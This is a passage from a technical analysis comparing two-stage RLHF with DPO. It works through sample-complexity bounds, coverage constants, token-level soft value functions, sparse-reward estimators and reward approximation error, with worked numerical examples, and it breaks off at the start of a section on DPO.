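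Suppose μ gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The first coefficient is then a million, while at β = 0.5 the second is 1.76 + 0.24 + 0.24, or about 2.2.

The smaller coefficient requires pessimism, as in the four-response example of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Zhao and colleagues subtract from each fitted reward an amount that reflects its uncertainty, so that with high probability r̂ never exceeds r. The error q is then zero or negative everywhere. Moving from π_β to π̂ shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors, so the mean squared error is greatest at π_β, and coverage of π_β is enough. The method uses numerical rewards, and an extension handles comparisons.

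Their bound still depends on dimension. For linear rewards, the coefficient is the average of φ · Σ⁻¹φ over responses from π_β, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ under μ. If π_β is close to μ, this average is close to d. Multiplying it by log N gives d²/(βn), which is d times the large-sample value. Their lower bound instead contains the largest ratio π_β(y | x)/μ(y | x), and they do not resolve the difference between the two coefficients.

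The paper also considers penalties that discourage large departures from μ more strongly than KL does, such as the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of π/μ. For these penalties the coverage factor disappears, and on the order of log N/(βε) samples suffice, up to a constant that depends on the penalty's curvature. In simulations with linear rewards, reference policies with worse coverage gave consistently larger regularized gaps under the KL penalty, but the gaps were nearly equal under the χ² penalty once the sample was large.

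Coverage at the optimum cannot favor DPO when the reward features are combinations of the policy features. Every direction of the reward features is then also a direction of the policy features, so the worst variance ratio over the ten reward features is at most the worst ratio over all 1,000 policy features.

### When the bounds are vacuous

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy has a suboptimality gap above 1, so a bound of 1 or more on G gives no information. A learned policy's regularized gap can be compared with that of the reference policy μ, which needs no training. The regularized gap of μ is β log Z, averaged over prompts, minus its average reward. This is at most 1 and, by Hoeffding's lemma, at most 1/(8β), so a guarantee for the learned policy is useful only if it is below both numbers.

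The regularized bound d/(βn) is below 1/(8β) only when n > 8d, whatever the temperature β. When β < 1/8, the limit of 1 is stricter and requires n > d/β. At β = 0.1, this means more than 100 comparisons for the ten-feature reward model and more than 10,000 for DPO, which is exactly the number in the running example. The unregularized bound √(d/n) is below 1 only when n > d. With the smallest possible worst-direction coverage constants, the requirements at β = 0.1 rise to 25 (unregularized) and 250 (regularized) comparisons for the reward model, and to 250,000 and 2.5 million for DPO.

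These thresholds weaken Nika and colleagues' claim that two-stage RLHF has the smaller gap when n < d, which they describe as the usual case for large language models. With d = 4,096 features in both models, n = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the two published rates are 2.0 and 41. Both are vacuous, so their order doesn't show which gap is smaller, and with shared features the gaps are equal anyway.

When d_R < n < d_P, two-stage RLHF can have a useful guarantee while DPO does not. With 500 comparisons in the running example, √(d_R/n) is 0.14 and √(d_P/n) is 1.4. DPO's vacuous upper bound doesn't prove that it fails, but there is reason to expect it to overfit. When n is at most d_P, the feature differences Δψ_i are usually linearly independent, so some weight vector v makes v · Δψ_i positive for every comparison. This vector agrees with every label, including those where the annotator chose the worse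 response. Scaling it up drives the DPO loss toward zero, so only the length limit B or early stopping keeps the policy from fitting the noise.

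## Why a policy can need more dimensions than the reward

Two-stage RLHF has the smaller error bound only when d_P exceeds d_R. The running example assumed this by giving the policy 990 features that have no effect on the reward. A real policy can need extra features because it must reproduce the reference policy's behavior, and because it generates a response one token at a time, so each choice of token depends on what is likely to follow.

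### Representing the reference policy

The regularized optimum satisfies

log π_β(y | x) = log μ(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The log-linear class of Nika and colleagues has no built-in factor μ, so its features must express log μ as well as the reward. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, to which μ gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the only reward feature is conciseness, which is 1 for the first two responses and 0 for the others. A log-linear policy with only this feature gives the first two responses equal probability, whatever the feature's weight. It therefore can't represent μ or the optimum, since both give those two responses probabilities in the ratio 4 to 3. The class needs three features to represent every possible μ over four responses.

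However, the developer knows μ and can build it into the policy as a fixed factor:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) exp(θ · ψ(x, y)).

Shi and colleagues use this form. With it, the features ψ need to express only the reward, so d_P can be as small as d_R. The extra dimensions, such as the 990 in the running example, therefore come from training the weights that encode μ. A developer can't freeze only those weights, because a neural network doesn't store μ in a separate block. The developer could instead keep μ as a second, frozen network and train only a correction to it, but would then have to run both networks to generate text.

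### Choices made in sequence

A built-in μ does not remove the gap when the policy makes several choices in a row. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) gives the example of a maze. Learning the reward only requires seeing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without passing through a wall, while learning the policy directly requires data about the right direction at every cell. On a 10-by-10 grid with four directions, a policy written as a table has 300 free probabilities, while the reward might need only two features, one for reaching the goal and one for hitting a wall.

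Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to problems of this kind, using a Markov decision process. In each state s the policy chooses an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. They assume deterministic transitions, so the next state is a known function T(s, a). Annotators compare two trajectories, which are infinite sequences of states and actions, that begin in the same state. The Bradley–Terry model applies to the trajectories' total rewards,

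R(τ) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

With a linear reward, R(τ) is ω times the discounted sum of the features along the trajectory. The reward stage is therefore still a logistic regression with d_R weights, however long the trajectories are. Theorem 7.1 gives the same error order as before, Λ_R √(d_R/n), with the coverage constant computed from the discounted sums.

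Long trajectories do have a drawback that this rate doesn't include. At γ = 0.9, total rewards can differ by as much as 10, which can reduce the curvature of the logistic loss from 0.197 to 0.000045. This effect is missing from the proof because its curvature constant mistakenly contains 2F(1 − γ) instead of 2F/(1 − γ). For F = 1, correcting the error reduces the constant from 0.25 to 0.000000002.

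DPO needs a new derivation, because a policy affects which states it visits later. The paper works with the occupancy measure ν(s, a), the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Its log-linear class has

ν_θ(s, a) ∝ exp(θ · ψ(s, a)),

and d_P now counts the features in ψ. The objective is the average reward under ν minus β KL(ν ‖ ν_μ), where ν_μ is the occupancy measure of the reference policy. At the optimum ν*, up to a constant,

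β log(ν*(s, a) / ν_μ(s, a)) = r(s, a) + γ U(T(s, a)) − U(s).

Here U(s) is the long-run value of being in state s. The right-hand side, called the advantage of the action, includes both the immediate reward and how much the action improves the policy's long-run value.

If we sum the advantages along a trajectory with weights γ^t, the value of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the total is R(τ) − U(s_0). Two trajectories from the same starting state share U(s_0), so the difference between their total rewards depends only on the log-ratios of ν* to ν_μ. Nika and colleagues obtain their DPO loss by replacing ν* with ν_θ. The cancellation requires deterministic transitions. If the next state were random, the advantage would contain the average value of the possible next states, which would not cancel against the value of the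 state that actually came next.

Theorem 7.2 bounds DPO's error by a term of order Λ_P d_P/(βn), as in the single-choice case. The loss also contains an offset that is known in principle but hard to compute, because it depends on ν_μ at every state and action in the two trajectories. The paper suggests tuning the offset as a hyperparameter, although its value differs from one comparison to the next.

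The theorem requires the features ψ to express the advantage. According to Lemma 7.3, one combined feature for each reward feature is enough. The combined feature is the reward feature's current value, plus γ times its expected discounted total from the next state on, minus that total from the current state on. (The printed formula attaches the two totals to the wrong states.) There are only d_R combined features, so the lemma alone doesn't show that d_P must exceed d_R. But the expectations are taken under the optimal policy, which depends on the unknown weights ω. A developer therefore cannot compute the combined features in advance and has to choose a policy class that contains the optimal policy for every plausible ω.

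The proof also treats U as a sum of expected rewards, but in the penalized problem U includes the KL penalties too. The penalties are not linear in the reward features, so the lemma understates what ψ must express. Nika and colleagues say that simple rewards typically come with high-dimensional policies because the policy has to represent the value function, but they do not prove this.

### The token-by-token formula

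A language model faces the same kind of problem, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The formula for its optimal next-token probabilities follows directly from the formula for whole responses. Let h be the prompt and the tokens written so far. The probability that π_β continues with the token y_t is the total probability of all responses that begin with h and y_t, divided by the total for all responses that begin with h. Each response has probability μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), and Z(x) cancels. The result is

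π_β(y_t | h) = μ(y_t | h) exp( (q(h, y_t) − q(h)) / β ),

q(h) = β log E_μ[ exp(r/β) | h ],

where the expectation is over the ways in which μ might complete the text h.

Shi and colleagues write q as a recursion. For a finished response, q is the reward. For an unfinished one,

q(h) = β log Σ_s μ(s | h) exp(q(h, s)/β),

with the sum running over all possible next tokens s. The function q is a soft value function, a kind of average of the rewards of the possible completions that gives extra weight to the good ones. If μ would complete the text with equal probability to a response with reward 1 or one with reward 0, then q is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. A high temperature brings it close to the mean and a low one close to the maximum.

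The reward model only has to learn r, which scores finished responses. The policy has to learn q for every unfinished text, and q depends on how the reference model μ would continue that text. Changing μ changes q even if the reward stays the same. Shi and colleagues use this to explain why developers can get acceptable results with a small reward model but not with a very small policy. Swamy and colleagues make the related point that converting q into a policy takes only an exponential and a normalization, while converting a reward into q means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Fitting next-token probabilities directly to the comparisons therefore means fitting the more complicated function. For a single-token response, q equals r.

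### A two-token example

In this example, each response has two tokens. The first is A, B, C or D, and μ gives each a probability of 0.25. The second is either correct or wrong. The reward is ω if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise, so d_R = 1. The true ω is 1 and the temperature is 0.5. The first tokens differ only in the probability p that μ follows them with the correct second token.

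For a first token with chance p, the formula gives

q/β = log( 1 + p (e^(ω/β) − 1) ).

| First token | p | q/β if ω = 1 | q/β if ω = 0.5 | Optimal probability if ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.91 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The reward does not depend on the first token, but the optimal policy nearly doubles the probability of A, because A usually leads to a correct second token.

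For the second token, a policy with μ built in needs one weight, because the optimum multiplies the odds of the correct token by the same factor, e^(ω/β), about 7.4, after any first token. The first token needs more than one feature. With only one, changing ω would multiply all the differences in q/β by the same factor, but going from ω = 1 to ω = 0.5 multiplies the difference between A and B by 0.66, the difference between B and C by 0.49, and the difference between C and D by 0.33.

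The policy class needs three first-token features to contain the optimal policy for every ω. Each first token has q/β = log(1 + pu), where u = e^(ω/β) − 1. These functions are linearly independent for different positive values of p, because each becomes infinite at a different point, u = −1/p. The four values of q/β therefore span four dimensions as ω varies. Only their differences affect the policy, which leaves three dimensions. The weight for the second token adds one more, so d_P = 4, while d_R = 1. With 1,000 first tokens that all have different values of p, d_P would be 1,000 and d_R would still be 1.

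This count is for an exact representation. At β = 5, q/β is proportional to p to within about 10%, so a single feature equal to p would nearly suffice. The developer would still have to know p for every first token, meaning how well μ tends to finish after that token. A pretrained network's features may already contain some of this information, so it may have fewer weights to learn from comparisons than the example suggests.

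When the policy has a free weight for each first token, its implicit reward is a bonus for the first token plus a weight for a correct second token. The true bonuses are all zero, but DPO has to estimate them from noisy labels, and any error makes the policy favor some first tokens for no reason. With 1,000 first tokens and 10,000 comparisons, DPO's typical error in predicting a reward difference is 0.63, as in the running example, compared with 0.02 for a reward model with one weight. Shi and colleagues use a two-token task with a similar mechanism to prove their theorems about sparse rewards, in which most weights are zero.

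### DPO restricted to simple rewards

DPO doesn't have to use 1,000 weights here. Over whole responses, the regularized optimum is μ exp(r/β)/Z, which depends on a single unknown number, ω. More generally, for a linear reward r_ω with d_R features, define

π_ω(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r_ω(x, y)/β) / Z_ω(x),

and run DPO over these policies only. The implicit reward of π_ω is r_ω(x, y) − β log Z_ω(x), and the last term cancels in every comparison, as before. The DPO loss becomes

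−(1/n) Σ_i log σ( ω · Δφ_i ),

which is exactly the loss of the reward stage in two-stage RLHF. Restricted DPO therefore finds the same weights ω̂ on every dataset and returns π_ω̂, the same policy as two-stage RLHF with an exact second stage. Its error obeys the same bounds, √(d_R/n) and d_R/(βn), with the same coverage constants. The policy dimension does not appear.

DPO with ten free weights in the running example was a special case. The general argument holds without log-linear policies or a log-linear μ, and it applies to responses of any length. Knowing the reward features is what reduces the number of labels needed, and a separate reward model is only one way to impose that knowledge.

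### Information and the search over policies

Swamy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for general models. They begin by asking why learning a reward model first should help, which is not obvious. The reward model is computed from the comparisons, so by the data-processing inequality from information theory, it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The responses that the policy generates in the second stage add no information either, because the same reward model scores them.

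With matching model classes it does not help, as in the earlier case of shared features. Theorem 2.2 takes as reward functions the log-probabilities of the policies in the class, and replaces the KL penalty by a bonus for entropy, H(π), which measures how spread out the policy is. If the best-fitting reward is log π̂, the second stage maximizes

E_π[log π̂] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ π̂),

and the maximum is at π = π̂. The two stages return the policy that maximum likelihood would have found directly, however few comparisons there are and whatever they cover. Theorem 2.3 extends this to DPO with a reference policy, provided the policy class contains the policies that minimize the loss without any restriction.

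Theorem 3.1 covers the case where the reward functions form a smaller, simpler set. Two-stage RLHF then returns the maximum-likelihood policy among those that are optimal for some reward in the simple set. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and that the restricted maximum-likelihood policy, read as a reward, belongs to the simple set. Restricted DPO is the special case where the simple set consists of linear rewards with d_R features. Swamy and colleagues describe the two-stage method as proper learning, which means searching only the class that contains the target, whereas DPO searches a larger class. They note that a larger class can make the computation easier but requires more samples.

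In the linear theory, the developer keeps the set of reward functions simple by choosing d_R features. In practice, developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the parameter counts give no reason to expect the reward to be easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues propose that large networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even though the network could represent both. If so, the reward stage needs fewer labels when the reward (the verifier, in their terms) is simpler than the optimal policy (the generator). They list several possible causes for this tendency but do not prove that it holds for reward models. Testing it takes experiments, because the bounds in d_R assume a number of features fixed in advance.

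The hypothesis also implies that the advantage disappears with unlimited data, since the comparisons would determine the right choice at every point in the text. This agrees with the bounds, in which both errors go to zero while their ratio stays near d_P/d_R.

### Computing the restricted policy

Restricted DPO needs only d_R weights, but the fitted policy is hard to sample from, which is a reason to train a policy by reinforcement learning instead. Fitting ω̂ is easy because Z cancels from the loss. Generating text from π_ω̂ one token at a time, however, requires q, which averages over every possible completion. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 completions. Swamy and colleagues write that it is unclear how one could enforce the restriction except by the two-stage procedure.

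Sampling from π_ω̂ is possible without computing q, but it can take many attempts. One can draw a response from μ, accept it with probability exp((r_ω̂(x, y) − 1)/β), and repeat until one is accepted. The accepted responses follow π_ω̂ exactly if fitted rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average number of attempts per accepted response is e^(1/β)/Z. This is 2.2 in the two-token example, and in general it is at most 7.4 at β = 0.5 and at most about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

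The second stage of two-stage RLHF trains a network once to approximate the restricted policy π_ω̂. Its objective under the fitted reward is a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π_ω̂), so each improvement in the objective brings the network closer to π_ω̂ in KL divergence. The training needs only sampled responses and their scores, not Z or q. If the network cannot represent π_ω̂, the best it can do is the policy in its class with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ω̂), as Swamy and colleagues prove in Lemma 2.1.

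An imperfect approximation π̂ adds at most β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ω̂), averaged over prompts, to the bound of order Λ_R √(d_R/n) on the regularized gap. This is because the middle difference in the three-part split of the gap, given in the reward-learning section, can now be positive. In the two-token example with ω̂ = 1, a network that finds the best second-token probabilities but cannot change the first token has an added error of 0.13, which more labels would not reduce. In two-stage RLHF, the policy dimension therefore affects the size of the network, the number of unlabeled prompts m and the amount of computation, but not the number of human comparisons.

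*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second stage that makes the approximation explicit. For each prompt, it takes a short list of candidate responses and multiplies the current policy's probability of each one by an exponential of that response's reward. It then divides by the total, which is easy to compute for a short list, and trains the network to match the resulting distribution. The penalty is relative to the current policy instead of μ, so repeating the update keeps moving probability toward the highest-scoring candidates.

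In a test with a 410-million-parameter model, the trained policy scored the preferred response higher in 56.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO, averaged over three runs. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test used only two candidates per prompt, so it also gives little evidence of how well the method approximates π_ω̂ over all possible responses.

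## Sparse rewards when both models have the same number of features

The bounds so far assume that the developer has already chosen the d_R features the reward depends on, but often nobody knows these beforehand. Suppose instead that the reward model and the policy both have d features, but only k of the reward weights are nonzero. Such a reward is called k-sparse. In the running example, this means fitting a reward model to all 1,000 policy features (d = 1,000) without knowing that only ten of them matter (k = 10).

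Plain maximum likelihood estimates all 1,000 weights without exploiting the zeros, and its squared error in predicted reward differences is of order d/n. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies estimators that exploit the zeros. Its example is a buyer who compares smartphones mainly by price, camera quality and interface design, although a phone has thousands of other attributes.

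### Finding the features that matter

The ℓ0 norm of a weight vector is its number of nonzero entries. The ℓ0-constrained estimator is the weight vector with at most k nonzero entries that maximizes the likelihood of the data. In general, computing it means fitting a regression for every choice of k features out of d. For ten features out of 1,000 there are about 2.6 × 10^23 choices, so the estimator serves mainly as a benchmark.

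Yao and colleagues prove that its squared error ‖e‖²_M is of order

k log(d/k) / n.

The proof extends the argument for the reward-learning stage. Let S be the set of features with nonzero weight in either the true or the fitted reward. S has at most 2k members, and for a fixed S the earlier argument applies with 2k in place of d. But S depends on the labels, so the bound has to hold for every candidate set at once. There are at most (ed/k)^k candidate sets, where e ≈ 2.718. Splitting the failure probability δ among them adds the logarithm of their number, at most k log(d/k) + k, to the numerator.

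For large samples and uncorrelated features, the cost of not knowing the ten features is moderate.

| Method, at n = 10,000 | Squared error | Typical error of a reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| The ten features are known | 4k/n = 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Best sparse method, hardest case | about 8k log(d/k)/n = 0.037 | 0.19 |
| All 1,000 weights free | 4d/n = 0.4 | 0.63 |

A minimax lower bound of the same order, k log(d/k)/n, shows that no other estimator can achieve a better rate on every k-sparse problem. The constants in the two bounds are far apart, though. When reward differences are at most 1, the upper bound in the example is 6.5 and the lower bound is 0.000012.

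The ℓ1-regularized estimator is the practical substitute. It minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty α Σ_j |ω_j|, which is a convex problem and doesn't require knowing k. A weight stays at zero unless the gradient of the usual loss with respect to it exceeds α in magnitude. At the true weights, this gradient comes only from label noise. Its magnitude is of order 1/√n for a single feature and √(log d / n) for the largest of d features, so setting α just above the larger value keeps most irrelevant features out.

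Since the fitted weights minimize the penalized loss, half the curvature times ‖e‖²_M is at most 2α Σ_j |ω*_j|. A k-sparse vector of length at most F has Σ_j |ω*_j| ≤ F√k. With F fixed, the squared error is therefore of order

√(k log d / n),

which Yao and colleagues call the slow rate. It falls as 1/√n, whereas the ℓ0 error falls as 1/n.

The ℓ1 estimator reaches a fast rate of k log d/n under a restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires the data to vary enough along every direction in which the error can lie. When α is twice the size of the noise, the total absolute error on the irrelevant features is at most three times that on the k relevant ones. The condition then bounds the error on the relevant features by a multiple of √k ‖e‖_M, and dividing both sides of the inequality by ‖e‖_M gives ‖e‖_M of order α√k. The condition fails when two features are nearly identical in the data,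 such as a response's length in words and in characters.

As stated, the condition also conflicts with treating the length of feature vectors as a constant. It requires every feature to have a mean squared difference of at least 1/2, so some differences between feature vectors must have length at least √(d/2), or about 22 when d = 1,000. If the weights can have length 1, the model allows reward differences of 22, where the curvature of the loss is about 2 × 10^−10, and the bound contains the inverse square of that curvature. As with S_R, the fix is to restrict the fit to reward differences of at most 1. This keeps the curvature at least about 0.197, and the proof still works.

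### Sparsity in fitted reward models

Yao and colleagues test the ℓ1 penalty on language models with two preference datasets, rm-static and SHP. In one experiment they freeze Llama-3.2-1B and train only a final layer with 2,048 weights. The penalty improves test accuracy at every sample size they try, by at least 3% according to the paper.

| Dataset | Nonzero weights at n = 800 | Nonzero weights at n = 3,200 |
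|---|---|---|
| rm-static | 4.5% (about 92) | 7.5% (about 154) |
| SHP | 4.2% (about 86) | 7.2% (about 147) |

These percentages describe the fitted weights, not the true k. The penalty in this experiment was 0.5/√n, so it halved when the number of labels quadrupled, and more features passed the threshold. If the true reward used a small fixed set of features, the count should eventually level off. Here it rose by about 70%, which suggests that many features have small effects. With 154 nonzero weights, k log d is about 1,170, more than half of d, so the advantage in the rate is also modest.

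Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. A reward that depends only on politeness has k = 1 if one feature measures politeness. If the network spreads politeness over all 2,048 outputs of its last hidden layer, the same reward has k = 2,048, and an ℓ1 penalty on those weights cannot recover the one-feature description.

Penalizing only the last layer while training the whole network raises accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across three models and both datasets. For example, accuracy on rm-static rises from 66.8% to 67.7% for Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because the reported figure uses the penalty strength, out of 13, with the highest average test accuracy.

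### When DPO can use the same penalty

Yao and colleagues leave the extension to DPO for future work, but it follows directly for policies that choose a whole response at once. With a log-linear reference policy, DPO is reward learning on the policy's features, so if the true reward is k-sparse in those features, the weight vector v = β(θ − θ_μ) is k-sparse too. Adding α Σ_j |v_j| to the DPO loss therefore gives the same weights, and the same error, as an ℓ1-regularized reward model on the same features.

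The penalty must apply to the change from the reference policy μ, because a penalty on θ itself would pull the policy away from μ, whose weights may not be sparse.

In the running example, penalized DPO would close most of the gap with two-stage RLHF. The two methods still differ for policies that choose one token at a time.

### The two-token task

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has two tokens, y₁ and y₂, and the reward is the sum of a score for each. The first score is a weighted sum of d features, with only k nonzero weights:

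r(x, y₁, y₂) = ω · φ(x, y₁) + g(x, y₁, y₂).

The reward stage has to learn the sparse vector ω. The policy has to choose y₁ before it knows y₂, so by the token-by-token formula the optimal first-token probabilities are proportional to

μ(y₁ | x) exp( (ω · φ(x, y₁) + c(x, y₁)) / β ),

where c(x, y₁) = β log Σ_y₂ μ(y₂ | x, y₁) exp(g(x, y₁, y₂)/β) is the soft value of what is likely to follow. In the task c is itself a weighted sum of the d first-token features, c = w · φ, and in general none of its weights is zero. The weights that a first-token policy must learn are therefore those of ω + w. They are dense even though ω is sparse.

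A small example uses the same four first tokens as before, each with its own feature. A correct second token now has a reward of 0.5, the temperature is 0.5, and first token B has a bonus of 0.3.

| First token | Chance that μ continues correctly | Reward weight | Soft value | Policy weight, times β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
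| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The reward has one nonzero first-token weight and the policy has four. With 1,000 first tokens, ten of which carry a bonus, the reward would have ten nonzero weights and the policy would generally have 1,000. Both models have the same number of features, so we would expect no difference between the methods based on that number alone.

### The error rates for the task

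Theorems 10 and 11 of Shi and colleagues bound the error of both methods on this task. The squared error of the reward weights, in the data-weighted norm, is of order (k log d)/n with an ℓ0 constraint and √((k log d)/n) with an ℓ1 penalty. The error of DPO's first-token weights is at least of order d/n. The table gives these orders for d = 1,000 and k = 10, with all constants set to 1.

| Comparisons, n | ℓ0 reward error | ℓ1 reward error | DPO error |
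|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0069 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.00069 | 0.026 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000069 | 0.0083 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000069 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 |

The results assume that responses have exactly two tokens and that the weights for the second token are fixed, so each method estimates only the d weights for the first. The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is of order d² or more, which here means about a million comparisons, so it covers only the last two rows of the table.

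The ℓ0 reward error is smaller than the DPO error at every n, because k log d is 69 and d is 1,000. By these orders, the ℓ1 error is smaller than the DPO error only when n is less than d²/(k log d), about 14,500, and the DPO lower bound does not hold there. Once n exceeds d², the ℓ1 error is larger. The published orders therefore give no advantage to the ℓ1 estimator, the one a developer could compute, in the range where both results apply.

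The picture for the quality of the resulting policies is also mixed. The ℓ0 bound on the policy's gap is smaller than DPO's lower bound only for n between about

d² and d³/(k log d),

or between 1 million and 14.5 million comparisons. The range is a factor of d/(k log d) wide, and it would be empty if k were 145 or more.

### How much of the range is real

The upper end of the range comes from the proof technique. The ℓ0 bound on the policy's gap falls more slowly with n than DPO's lower bound, so the two must cross. A similar crossing appeared in the published comparison of √(d_R/n) with d_P/(βn), and the same correction applies here. With an exact second stage and the same assumptions about coverage, the ℓ0 gap is of order

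k log(d/k) / (βn), against d/(βn) for DPO.

The ratio is then d/(k log(d/k)), about 22 in the example, and it does not shrink as n grows.

The lower end, d², reflects the same limit as the condition on n in the earlier lower bound for DPO: when labels are scarce, guessing that all reward differences are zero can give an error below d/n. Suppose that feature vectors have length at most 1, that the d features vary equally, and that the weights have length at most F. The mean squared reward difference between compared responses is then at most 4F²/d, so a lower bound of d/n can be true only if

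n ≥ d² / (4F²).

With F = 1 and d = 1,000, the threshold is 250,000 comparisons. But the typical reward difference is then at most 0.063, so annotators are nearly indifferent between most pairs. For typical differences to stay a fixed share of the reward range as d grows, F has to grow as √d, which lowers the threshold to the order of d.

The choice of F also affects the ℓ1 rate. The slow-rate theorem of Yao and colleagues contains a factor for the typical size of a single feature difference, which is taken as constant in the order √(k log d/n). When d features share a total length of 1, that size is about 1/√d. Keeping the factor gives two consistent versions of the comparison, again with constants set to 1.

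| | F fixed | F growing as √d |
|---|---|---|
| DPO lower bound d/n holds from | d² = 1,000,000 | d = 1,000 |
| Slow ℓ1 error | √(k log d/(dn)) | √(k log d/n) |
| ℓ1 error is below d/n until | d³/(k log d) ≈ 14,500,000 | d²/(k log d) ≈ 14,500 |

Either way, the ℓ1 estimator beats the DPO lower bound over a range of n whose upper end is 14.5 times its lower end. It appears never to do so in the published orders because they combine the threshold from the first column with the ℓ1 rate from the second. When the restricted eigenvalue condition holds, the fast rate k log d/n also removes the upper end of the range, so the estimator continues to beat the bound for all larger n.

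Sparse estimation can also help below the threshold. With F = 1, the error k log(d/k)/n drops below the error of guessing zero at about 11,500 comparisons. For arbitrary dense weights, no method can do much better than guessing zero until n is on the order of 250,000. On the hardest problems of each kind, a sparse reward model can learn something reliable from the labels between these sample sizes, while a dense policy cannot.

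### A sparsity penalty on the first-token policy

Adding an ℓ0 or ℓ1 penalty to DPO's first-token weights cannot recover the loss if those weights can be any vector of bounded length. The d/n lower bound is minimax, so it applies to every way of computing weights from the labels, including penalized ones. The penalty also makes the guarantee worse, because it favors sparse vectors and the correct weights are dense. With k = d, the slow ℓ1 rate is of order √(d log d/n), which is 0.083 at a million comparisons, compared with 0.001 for d/n.

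The lower bound does not apply if the developer knows w. The developer can then write the first-token weights, measured as a change from μ, as (ω + w)/β and penalize only ω, which is k-sparse. The soft value cancels from the loss once the second token is included, so DPO solves the same ℓ1-regularized regression as the reward stage. This is the restricted form of DPO from the previous section with a sparsity penalty added. In the two-token task, the developer could compute w, because the second-token weights are fixed and c requires only a sum over second tokens. For long responses, the corresponding sum is too large to compute. Two-stage RLHF avoids this sum because it applies the penalty to the reward model and learns the dense weights from unlabeled prompts in the second stage.

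DPO produces a kind of sparsity without any penalty. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) approximate the network as linear in its parameters near the starting point, which gives each comparison a feature vector with one entry per parameter. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries are close to zero. They attribute this to the many tokens that the preferred and rejected responses often share, whose contributions cancel when one response's features are subtracted from the other's.

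This does not reduce the number of labels needed the way a sparse reward does. In the smallest model, 10% of the parameters is still about 12 million, far more than the number of comparisons in a typical dataset. The theory also assumes that some change to the parameters agrees with every label, including the mistaken ones, and DPO overfits in that case.

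## The cost of a reward model that is too small

The bounds so far assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, in which case a smaller d_R is always better. Suppose the true reward in the running example also depends weakly on some of the other 990 features, such as vocabulary. A ten-feature model then can't match it, however many comparisons people label. The reward approximation error, ε_app, is the largest difference between the true reward and its best linear fit over all prompts and responses. Suppose ε_app is 0.05 for the ten-feature model, or 5% of the reward range.

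### The constant term for two-stage RLHF

Theorem 6.1 of Nika and colleagues adds one term to the earlier bound:

G(π̂) ≤ D(π̂) + Θ( Λ_R √(d_R/n) ) + 2ε_app, up to logarithms.

The proof returns to the sum over responses of (π_β − π̂)(r − r̂). It splits the reward error r − r̂ into r − r_ω* and r_ω* − r̂, where r_ω* is the best linear fit to r and r̂ is the fitted reward. The first difference is at most ε_app in absolute value for every response. The absolute differences between two policies' probabilities at one prompt add up to at most 2, so this part contributes at most 2ε_app. The second part is the estimation error from before.

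The constant term can reflect an actual loss. Suppose two responses have identical reward features but true rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. The best linear fit gives both 0.5, so ε_app is 0.05. Two-stage RLHF keeps the odds between them the same as under μ. If μ nearly always gives the worse response, so does the learned policy, and it loses nearly 0.1 at any n.

At other prompts the same error does no harm. If the best response beats every other by more than 2ε_app, r_ω* also ranks it first, and a policy that follows r_ω* at a low temperature still selects it.

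The theorem can also understate the cost. Its proof reuses the bound on the weight error e, which assumed that the labels follow a linear reward. Here they follow r, so the gradient of the loss at ω* contains a systematic part as well as noise, and maximum likelihood converges to weights other than ω*. Each reward difference under r_ω* is wrong by at most 2ε_app, and the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so each predicted preference probability is wrong by at most ε_app/2. Following this through the earlier inequalities replaces 2ε_app by

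2ε_app (1 + Λ_R/S_R).

In the following example, the reward model is a constant plus a weight times a single feature. Its best fit, 0.5 times the feature, differs from each true reward by 0.05.

| Response | Feature | True reward | Reward fitted to comparisons of A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |

If annotators compare only A with B, the model learns that 0.1 more of the feature lowers the reward by 0.05 and extrapolates this to C. At a low temperature, the second stage then chooses A and loses 0.5, which is ten times ε_app. Shi and colleagues give a safer bound for unlimited data. When the policy class can express every reward in the reward class, the regularized gap is at most the largest error that the maximum-likelihood reward makes in any reward difference.

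### What DPO avoids, and on what condition

For DPO, Theorem 6.2 of Nika and colleagues gives

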